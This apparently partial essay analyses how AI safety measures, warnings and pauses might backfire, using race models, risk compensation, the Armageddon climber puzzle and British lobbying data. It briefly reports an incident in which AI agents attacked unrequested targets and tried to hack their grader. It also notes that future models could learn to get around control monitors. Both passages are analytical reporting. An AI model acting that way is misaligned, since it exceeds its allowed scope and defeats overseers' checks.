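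As in the toy model, once companies reach a level of performance that they can't afford to exceed, any improvement in safety reduces risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, because careless companies are already at that limit. Among more cautious companies, a small improvement may do nothing, and only a very large one is guaranteed to help.

Modeling Cooperation notes that total risk can increase in the model only under restrictive assumptions that are "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell's model produces an increase much more readily, so neither model is a good guide to how often compensation exceeds the safety gain. Modeling Cooperation also notes that the model treats the limit on performance as fixed. If safety research helps companies push past that limit, even careless companies will compensate to some extent.

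Both models assume that developers respond to the level of danger, but people under competitive pressure may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. The researchers varied the maximum risk, but unsafe choices depended on the state of the race, not on the level of risk. If AI companies behave the same way, making the technology safer won't make them more reckless, because danger wasn't restraining them. But a short game is weak evidence about company executives, who have far more to lose and more time to think.

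Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer limited instead by competition. This developer may worry about AI as much as any safety researcher, but it can't slow down much because a rival is only a year behind. It has a "safety budget", meaning the amount of usefulness it will give up for safety. If the budget stays the same, a technique that sacrifices less usefulness lets the developer get more protection. The developer would be compensating if it cut the budget because the technique sacrificed so little. So it would help to know whether companies that adopt a new safeguard keep their old ones, which is easier to observe than how afraid their leaders are.

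### The doomed climber

Safety measures might do harm even if nobody responds to them by taking more risks. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, ask readers to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so refusing is kinder. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while one from higher up could kill her.

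The three philosophers apply this to AI using four premises:

1. **Certain failure.** An AI safety failure will occur. They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** The expected power of AI at its first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
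4. **Common decency.** If one expects an act to make things go worse than not doing it, one shouldn't do it.

Together, these premises imply that people should not try to make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle because the conclusion is highly implausible but the reasoning seems sound, and they challenge readers to say which premise is false. They don't object to safety measures in general. For example, sterilizing surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later.

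The comparison premise is more plausible than it may look. AI grows more powerful over time, so if a measure postpones the first failure, the system that fails will be more powerful. This would be true even if developers were already going as fast as they could.

The first premise is much easier to doubt, and a lot depends on it. Suppose that without safety measures, failure is certain and would do 10 units of harm. With them, failure would do 15 units of harm but happens only with probability *q*. The expected harm is then 15*q*, so the measures are worthwhile whenever *q* is below two thirds. When *q* is 60%, for example, the expected harm is 9 units instead of 10, so the measures help even though failure is still likely and would be worse.

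Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject this premise optimists, and argue that safety would have to improve faster than danger grows. They give three reasons to doubt that it can. Safety depends on fallible people, rules and equipment, which limits how reliable it can get ("bottlenecking"). It also requires precision, and each step toward perfection is harder than the one before, whereas even random uses of great power can do a lot of damage (the "perfection barrier"). And if AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may be equal on average but still fluctuate, and a brief period when the power to harm is greater is enough for a disaster ("equilibrium fluctuation").

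These points have some force when the stakes can grow without limit. If safety measures allowed AI to become so powerful that a failure would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 10, *q* would have to be below 1%. But these points show only that safety is difficult, not that failure is certain. They also assume that developers will keep making AI more powerful indefinitely. If developers stopped at some level, or society stopped them, the harm would be limited and a realistic improvement in reliability could be enough.

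Another reply is to accept that a failure will happen and reduce the damage, which Cappelen and colleagues call mitigation. A net under the climber would keep a higher fall from doing more harm. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antiviral drugs against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. But they doubt that mitigation could do much against a final catastrophe, because it faces the same three obstacles and some losses are irreversible.

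They also warn that mitigation could change when failures occur. Suppose the harm equals the square of the number of years until failure, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units of harm. If mitigation instead makes failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same but the expected harm rises to 125, because the later failure is so much worse. But mitigation is also supposed to reduce the harm, and in this example a reduction of more than a fifth would make it worthwhile. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, since they would slow the climber's fall even while helping her climb higher.

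A third group of replies, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, objects to judging safety measures by the first failure alone. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack worse, because that attack will now hit the town, but it obviously saves lives. Cappelen and colleagues describe holism as a challenge to the comparison premise, but the example undermines the second premise, because it shows that a worse first failure can be part of a better overall outcome. They answer that AI is less predictable. A small disaster might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one, and fewer accidents might attract investment that brings the final catastrophe forward. Both are possible, but they are empirical claims about how people would react and don't follow from the four premises.

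Other holists hope that people will learn from failures, or that the benefits of AI will outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider the second hope too speculative to rely on. They reply to the first that if safety makes a single climb worse, it makes every climb worse. This reply assumes that the climbs are unrelated, but anyone who expects to learn from them denies this. Still, learning doesn't clearly favor safety measures, since people could learn from a small early failure with less harm than from a large late one.

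The argument is a good reason to be suspicious of measures that only postpone a failure, but it is much weaker against measures that make a failure substantially less likely ever to happen.

### Problems that decision-makers can see

Wei Dai's worry that safety work could hasten releases depends on which problems researchers solve. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, published in November 2025, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. For example, a model that will help anyone build a biological weapon has a legible problem. As an example of illegible problems, Dai has pointed to unsolved philosophical questions about what an AI should value.

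Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it solves a visible problem, which will take three years. A hidden problem will take five years to solve, so the world will be exposed to it for two years. If outside researchers help solve the visible problem a year sooner, the company will release the system a year sooner, and the researchers' success will have lengthened the most dangerous period to three years.

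Dai concludes that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, since decision-makers will then wait for a solution. This implies that work on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful once everyone notices it, if other hidden problems remain. Dai therefore wants researchers to be ready to move on then. But problems become visible gradually, as one commenter pointed out, and working on a half-understood problem may be a good way to help others see it.

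The most important objection is that companies deploy AI despite visible problems. A commenter called Dai's premise "the halt assumption" and offered a counterexample. About a week after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter expected competition to push companies into releasing even a system clearly shown to have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe.

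If a release will happen in two years no matter what, solving the visible problem by then makes the system safer and takes no time away from the hidden one. Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do delay releases. That keeps the argument valid but makes the claim much narrower. A problem can be obvious without delaying anything, so researchers would need to know what a particular company is waiting for. The Grok case is only one example, and the contract doesn't show what the Pentagon would do about a danger it considered catastrophic.

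Another commenter distrusted arguments that a straightforward improvement is bad because of how other people will respond. Dai answered that one could defend capabilities research in the same way, since more capable AI is also good if everyone else does their part and keeps it safe. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds the dangerous thing. That difference may justify requiring better evidence to abandon safety work than to abandon capabilities work, but it can't establish what effects either will have.

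Solving visible problems may also help researchers solve hidden ones, which was part of Christiano's case for feedback training. Dai doubts that the hidden problems depend much on the visible ones, and suggests looking for even more obscure problems. But if the most visible problems are usually the most important, as one critic thought possible, Dai's advice would also backfire, by moving scarce researchers from urgent work to fruitless speculation. The critic asked for examples of problems that once seemed obscure and now seem obviously important, which would be a sensible test.

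### False reassurance

The analysis so far assumes that developers know how safe their systems are. If they overestimate safety, compensation can do more damage. In the toy model with no technical limit and *s* at 2, the developer chooses *c* = 1 and the risk is 50%. Suppose a new method raises *s* to 2.2, but the developer believes it has raised it to 3. The developer now chooses *c* = 1.5, and the true chance of disaster is 1.5/2.2, or about 68%. The risk rose because the developer overestimated a real improvement in safety. If a technical limit had kept *c* at 1, the risk would have fallen to about 45% despite the mistake.

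The harm here comes from misjudging how much the new method reduces risk. A developer that always overestimates safety by the same proportion will run a higher risk throughout, but in the toy model further safety work won't make this worse. Trammell therefore suggests favoring work that reduces risk by more than people think. This approach is limited because a company has to know about a method to use it.

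Misleading tests can make a system seem safer than it is. The benchmark scores examined in "Safetywashing" could mislead developers as well as the public. Training can also remove the signs of misbehavior that testers look for without removing the misbehavior.

Outside pressure can also produce false reassurance. Redwood Research points out that a company trying to satisfy its employees, the public or a regulator will choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them. If those people understand the risks poorly, their demands may lead to "safety theater", which reassures people without making anyone safer. Making a company more willing to spend on safety in general won't fix this, so Redwood suggests pressing for specific measures that outsiders can check.

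Better information about failures is the most direct remedy. Tests that expose dangerous behavior can show a developer that it has underestimated the risk and give it a reason to hold back. One of Trammell's readers proposed publicizing cases where a project's reputation far exceeds its actual effect. Another thought that much technical safety research already helps by giving developers a shared understanding of the danger. Without it, the most optimistic developer may go ahead while the others wait.

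Redwood also favors AI control, which means safeguards meant to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. Part of the appeal is that outsiders can test whether these safeguards work, even at a company that isn't very committed to them. But a reader of Redwood's post warned that many of the monitors can themselves be attacked, and that AI systems keep getting better at hacking. People could keep trusting a safeguard because it passed its tests against one generation of models, even after the next generation has learned to get around it.

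## Warnings that feed competition and polarisation

Warning developers who underestimate a danger should lead them to take smaller risks, but anyone who hears that AI could overpower humanity also learns how powerful it might become. Some people respond by trying to build it themselves, more carefully than they expect others to. A government may decide that it can't let a rival have the technology first. A political party may come to see AI safety as its opponents' cause and resist measures it would otherwise have accepted.

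### Companies founded by worried people

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had founders who thought AI might be extremely dangerous. Shane Legg cofounded DeepMind in 2010 and told an interviewer the next year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

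Three months later, Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. The emails came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI has also published some of them. In another of the emails, from November 2015, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

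The founders hoped to avoid a contest. Greg Brockman, another cofounder, wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and get people thinking about humanity winning rather than any one company. But on launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's whole staff, and he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By February, Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and would beat OpenAI unless it hired the best people.

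The same reasoning led to more companies, and each new founder could cite the existing ones as a reason to start another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be among the leaders. Musk left OpenAI after his cofounders refused to give him more control, and launched xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that Musk and Altman were racing each other to build superintelligence because both feared it.

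Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent more than two decades warning that AI could kill everyone. In a 2023 post on Twitter, Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been needling a critic, so the post is better evidence that the warnings influenced him than that they mattered more than anything else.

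The founders may also have had less noble motives. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) describes documents in which OpenAI's leaders worried in 2017 that Musk "could become a dictator". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the industry's real motive was power. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle how freely OpenAI could depart from its founding promises. If the founders mainly wanted power, they might have started these companies even without warnings about extinction. But a person can want power and also fear what others would do with it, and warnings about how much power AI could bring appeal to both feelings.

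People disagree about whether all this brought dangerous AI closer. One argument that it did is that DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build AGI when most researchers considered the goal disreputable, and so attracted money and talent to it years early. OpenAI also released ChatGPT, which people on both sides of the dispute estimate sped up AI by between one and sixteen weeks. Those estimates leave out everything else OpenAI did, such as showing other companies how much language models improve with size.

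The opposing argument starts from Altman's premise. Google had the researchers, the computers and the money, and its employees invented the transformer without OpenAI's help. Computing power was getting cheaper, so somebody would eventually have trained large language models and noticed that they worked. Without the founders who worried about AI, it might have arrived a little later at companies that did less safety research. OpenAI developed much of the feedback training that companies now use, and Anthropic did influential work on interpretability.

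This defense has the same weakness as Christiano's defense of feedback training. If someone else would have built AI at about the same time, someone else might also have developed the safety methods. To do good on balance, a new company has to reduce risk by more than the lost preparation time would have. Suppose each extra year of preparation would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and the company brings AGI forward by two years. It then has to remove more than two points of risk through its own practices and its influence on others. Nobody knows the risk added or the risk removed well enough to say whether OpenAI or Anthropic has done this.

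The effect on the number of competitors is clearer. OpenAI's founders feared that one company would control AI, so they set out to give DeepMind a serious rival. They succeeded, which made control by one company less likely but also created a race.

### How rivals affect one another's caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

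A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures the teams' enmity, from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. When *µ* is large, a weak team gains little by abandoning its precautions, because it will probably lose anyway.

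Suppose two teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, each make the best choice they can given what the other is doing.

If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by about half a point. It would also add a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. Starting from complete safety, the gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to reduce safety, and the chance of disaster is zero.

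If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is to set safety at half its capability (*s* = *c*/2). A team with the maximum capability of 2 takes full precautions, while a team with 0.5 takes only a quarter of them. The more capable team wins, with an average capability of 4/3, so its average safety is two thirds and the chance of disaster is one third.

If both teams know everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose it is ahead by 0.3. The other team considers losing no better than a disaster, so it would drop every precaution if that would let it win. To be sure of winning, the leader has to limit its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. It can be completely safe only with a lead of at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 42%.

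The same formulas give the chance of disaster for other cases with *µ* = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a curse of too much information. Among bitter rivals, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and highest when they know everyone's. Additional teams usually increase the risk, although they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. So the model supports the complaint that worried founders made AI more dangerous by adding competitors, provided that those founders were about as hostile to one another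 as anyone else would have been.

The effect of a warning in this model depends on what people come to fear. Enmity is the difference in value between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the difference between winning and a disaster. A government that values its own success at 1 and both a rival's success and a disaster at 0 has an enmity of 1. If scientists convince it that a disaster would be far worse, at −9, its enmity falls to 0.1. If its rival is convinced too, the chance of disaster in a race with full information falls from 42% to about 5%.

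Warning competitors that AI could kill everyone, whoever builds it, should make them more careful, while warning them that whoever builds it first will rule the world should make them less careful. People often give both warnings at once. In a widely read 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Readers who accept that have reason to take the risks of AI seriously, but also to accept more of them to avoid losing the race.

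### When it helps to know where a rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop this assumption because research involves luck. In their model of two competing states, a state whose score is ahead by *d* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62% of the time when *m* is 1 and more than 99% of the time when *m* is 10.

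States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut corners to get ahead, or that they are far apart, in which case the one behind has little reason to take risks and the leader can be careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger only when the race is highly decisive. In their main illustration, public information is more dangerous than private information when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and safer below that. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners helps so little that even evenly matched rivals mostly avoid it.

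They illustrate the benefit of information with the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States hurried to catch up, but when it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Similarly, Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to promote the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

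Their example of the opposite effect is Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program a low priority, but the launch showed the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States put up its own satellite four months later. These examples are better evidence that information affects speed than that it affects safety, since none of the races ended in the kind of accident the models describe.

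Whether a close race is riskier than a lopsided one also depends on how hostile the rivals are to each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model in which a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that is far behind and can't accept losing may have only reckless options left. This fits the game experiment on falling behind in an AI race, where unsafe choices depended on the players' positions.

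In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that leading AI companies regularly published their results and still invested in safety, which they took as a sign that the race to build AI wasn't very decisive. That evidence has become less reassuring. They expect a race to be highly decisive when a new technology refines an existing one, because developers then know how to turn effort into progress. That describes AI in 2026 better than it did a decade ago, since companies now make rapid progress by extending methods they already understand. They also caution against putting too much trust in any single model, including theirs.

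It can be hard to say whether rivals are close even with good information. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, put the American lead over China in AI models at about seven months and attributed it to a roughly tenfold advantage in computing power. The article argued that even this short lead is critical because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defenses before others have the same abilities. An official could decide that seven months leaves some time for additional precautions, or none.

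### Whether racing is the safe response

Someone who accepts the warnings about a rival may still think racing is prudent. *Against racing to AGI* disputes this on grounds of national self-interest. It begins with payoffs that supporters of racing might accept. Two states get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

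The paper lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both states race, because haste increases the chances of war, misuse and loss of control. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because building AGI first may not bring complete dominance. A rival whose AI is only slightly weaker might still be able to defend itself, and it could steal the leading model or sabotage the data centers that run it.

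The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only just correct, because racing and holding back both give 3 if the other state holds back. If the other state races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. A state that can't influence its rival therefore never does worse by racing.

So the argument depends on whether holding back makes the rival less likely to race. If the rival races with probability *p* when one races and *q* when one holds back, the expected payoffs are 3 − 2*p* for racing and 3 − 3*q* for holding back. Holding back is better if *q* is less than two thirds of *p*. For example, holding back would have to reduce the chance that the rival races from 90% to below 60%. The paper uses its payoffs only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold doesn't mean much, but it does show that a small influence on the rival might not be enough.

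*Against racing to AGI* gives some reasons to expect a state's choice about racing to have a large influence on its rival. A state that races frightens its rival and makes cooperation look hopeless. One that holds back can still offer verifiable agreements, and can threaten sanctions or sabotage if its rival breaks them. The paper also argued in 2025 that governments weren't yet in a real race, since they were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave many leading models away. If so, a state that expects a race could cause one by preparing for it.

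The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. It also sets aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If extinction would be much worse, and a second racer added enough to the risk, the payoff when both race could fall below 0, and holding back would be better even against a rival that is certain to race. Opponents of racing therefore have good reason to talk about extinction, as long as they don't also persuade people that losing would be just as bad.

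### Public opinion and party politics

Opinion polls in the United States show very little of the partisan split we would expect if warnings had turned one political party against AI safety. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC published in October 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that the concern was bipartisan and that few people thought either party was better at handling AI. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

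A poll can't show what caused these opinions. Warnings about extinction may have made people worry about AI, but about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under control, and a truck driver told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job. General agreement can also break down when a party's leaders take sides on a particular law. But so far, few voters seem to associate the issue with a party they dislike.

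Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump has opposed slowing AI down out of concern that China would gain an advantage, although even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. In the poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, and a science teacher in Utah complained about his opposition to regulation.

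None of this shows that the warnings turned him against safety, because his reported objection is about China, not the people giving the warnings. But if China is his main reason, the size of the slowdown he would accept may depend on how close he thinks China is. A warning about a rival's progress could then undo the effect of a warning about the technology.

Organized opposition to AI safety rules doesn't follow party lines. Transformer reported that by April 2026 Leading the Future, an industry-backed network of super PACs, had endorsed five Democrats and named 13 House Republicans as its champions. It claimed to have raised $140 million, while the rival Public First network had just reported $6.3 million in new donations. Pressure for safety rules may have provoked some of this spending, but companies usually oppose rules they expect to lose money from, whatever tone supporters of the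 rules take.

### Activism that repels people

Activists can also damage their cause by how they behave. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments about movements such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants who read about extreme protests, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, supported the movement less than those who read about milder ones. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its central cause less. But a radical group can also make a moderate group in the same movement look more reasonable, according to *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022). None of these experiments concerned AI.

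The most serious case involving AI came in April 2026, when someone allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that the most extreme campaigners for stopping AI, who had called him a mass murderer, were using language that was always likely to lead to violence. Yudkowsky replied that people shouldn't stop discussing important matters because a madman might do something stupid. The writer Sarah Haider thought people who believe AI could kill everyone have to choose between playing down the danger and accepting some risk of violence. She didn't hold them responsible for the attack, but said they couldn't claim they had nothing to do with it.

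Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of a small technical community warning the public about extinction before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. The community's protests made cautious demands with limited appeal, such as asking company leaders to commit to a pause if everyone else did. On this view, the movement should organize better rather than soften its warnings.

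The October poll gives no sign that the attack made Americans more comfortable with AI. But it didn't measure attitudes toward activists, and people can share a movement's worries while refusing to associate with it.

### ControlAI's reply

Some campaigners think that fear of these side effects has done more harm than the side effects themselves. ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and for a ban on superintelligence. Alfour, who devised its strategy, argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that most politicians need informing rather than persuading, because they have never heard the case. Experts had told ControlAI that extinction was too extreme a subject for politicians and that it should talk about current problems instead. It ignored this advice and emailed British lawmakers to ask for meetings. In a little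 over a year, it briefed more than 150 of them, and 112 supported its campaign.

Alfour thinks the safety community has been ten years late in informing the public and its leaders, and that this delay gave AI companies a head start. The companies' history gives this some support, because their future founders heard the warnings early, while most voters and lawmakers heard them much later, if at all. Warnings that reach only people able to build AI can prompt some of them to start companies, but can hardly lead to regulation.

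lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, gives later figures. By May 2026, after 16 months, there were 125 signatures: 93 from the Parliament in Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three employees had done most of this work, starting without any contacts. Of the politicians who weren't already supporters when ControlAI met them, about 48.5% signed. The post compares this with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 246 members of both houses in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI's Westminster signatures came at a rate of about 70 a year, on a much less familiar subject. The post was written with ControlAI's help by members of a group that works with it, as they disclose.

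One commenter on Alfour's essay counted only about 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters, and noted that another motion critical of AI had recently attracted 33. The commenter looked up five of the signatories and found that only one had said anything publicly about superintelligence. Another critic argued that passing a law that would cost companies a lot of money would require much firmer conviction than signing a vague statement. The statement does say that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security", but the only action it calls for is binding regulation, which the government had already promised.

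ControlAI has since asked for more, drafting a bill against the development of superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). So some of the signatories backed a specific and demanding policy, but they haven't changed the government's position.

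This is good evidence against the claim that politicians will dismiss anyone who mentions extinction. It is weaker evidence about politicians who declined a meeting or were never asked, since those who accept one are probably more open to the subject. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* still advises campaigners to begin with something else. It cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and notes that US policy had still moved toward removing barriers for the industry. If most voters already agree, the harder task may be getting them to care enough to influence politicians.

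ControlAI's results are also weak evidence about races between states. Britain isn't one of the two leading competitors in AI, so an alarmed British lawmaker is more likely to call for regulation than for a national program to build superintelligence first. An American lawmaker who hears the same briefing could do either. By May 2026, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices. What they do about China will be a better test of whether ControlAI's warnings can feed a race.

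## Pauses and limits that move progress elsewhere

Slowing AI down would give researchers and governments more time to prepare, but it could also raise the risk. A careful developer that slows down may lose its lead to a less careful one. Chips and ideas may accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in progress when it ends. A limit on one kind of progress may push developers toward another kind that is harder to control.

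These worries became practical in late 2026, when leading American companies began to hold back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He had also been alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them.

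*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. The same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become.

### How a careful developer loses its lead

Suppose a careful company will reach some dangerous level of AI in 24 months, and a less careful rival will reach it in 26. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the careful company reaches it first and 20% if the rival does. Each extra month before anyone reaches that level lowers both probabilities by half a percentage point, because the world is better prepared.

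| Who pauses | Who gets there first | When | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Careful company | Month 24 | 10% |
| Careful company, for one month | Careful company | Month 25 | 9.5% |
| Careful company, for six months | Rival | Month 26 | 19% |
| Both, for six months | Careful company | Month 30 | 7% |

A company acting alone can safely pause only for as long as its lead. If it is two months ahead of a less careful company and pauses for six, the world gains only two months before the less careful company moves ahead.

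Most of the harm in this example comes from the rival being less careful than the leader. If the two were equally careful, the same six-month pause would reduce the risk to 9%. The example also assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the leader's. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", so a leader that slows down may slow its followers too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example encourages others to copy its safety practices but also to race toward superintelligence.

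In practice, AI companies have short leads over their competitors. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He therefore considers six weeks a very substantial delay. A commenter added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could shrink its lead more than the delay itself.

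Governments could also affect the pace of AI by changing the price of computing power through taxes, limits on chip supply or subsidies for some developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between performance, which helps them beat competitors, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster. In this model, a higher price for computing power makes identical developers safer if and only if performance scales faster than safety.

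Suppose that doubling the computing power a developer buys doubles performance but raises protection by only 41%. If the price of computing power doubles and budgets stay the same, developers can afford half as much. Performance falls by half and protection by 29%, so each system has more protection relative to its performance. If protection scaled faster than performance, a higher price would reduce protection relative to performance, and a general subsidy would help. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to say which case applies to AI.

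In the model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, though it would also concentrate power. The effect of smaller subsidies depends on who gets the money. Subsidizing the more productive developer is often better than subsidizing a competitor. Subsidizing a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, meaning that it thinks safety is harder to achieve, usually helps as well. But if that developer is only somewhat more safety-conscious, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. It is therefore unsafe to assume, as some objections to pausing do, that any advantage for a slightly more careful company is good for everyone.

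### What accumulates during a pause

An overhang is a stock of unused chips, ideas or models that developers could turn into rapid progress once a limit ends.

Suppose AI improves by one level a year and becomes dangerous at level 4. A ban on training better models begins after year 1 and ends after year 3. If companies keep buying chips and discovering better methods at the old rate, they can train a level 3 model as soon as the ban ends and reach level 4 in year 4, the same year as without the ban. Safety researchers also lose the year they would have spent studying level 2 models. A ban that also halves the growth in chips and methods delays level 4 by one year, and a ban that stops this growth delays it by two.

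A long pause that ends suddenly is more worrying. If the ban lasted until year 5 and nothing else slowed down, AI would jump from level 1 to level 5, past the dangerous level, and nobody would have any experience with the levels in between.

Anthropic's six-week delay may be a small example of progress catching up. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, reports that the group's forecasting model estimates the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can use what it learns when training begins. But the estimate leaves out much of the delay's purpose. The six weeks could be worth far more than three days if they make the model harder to steal or better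 aligned.

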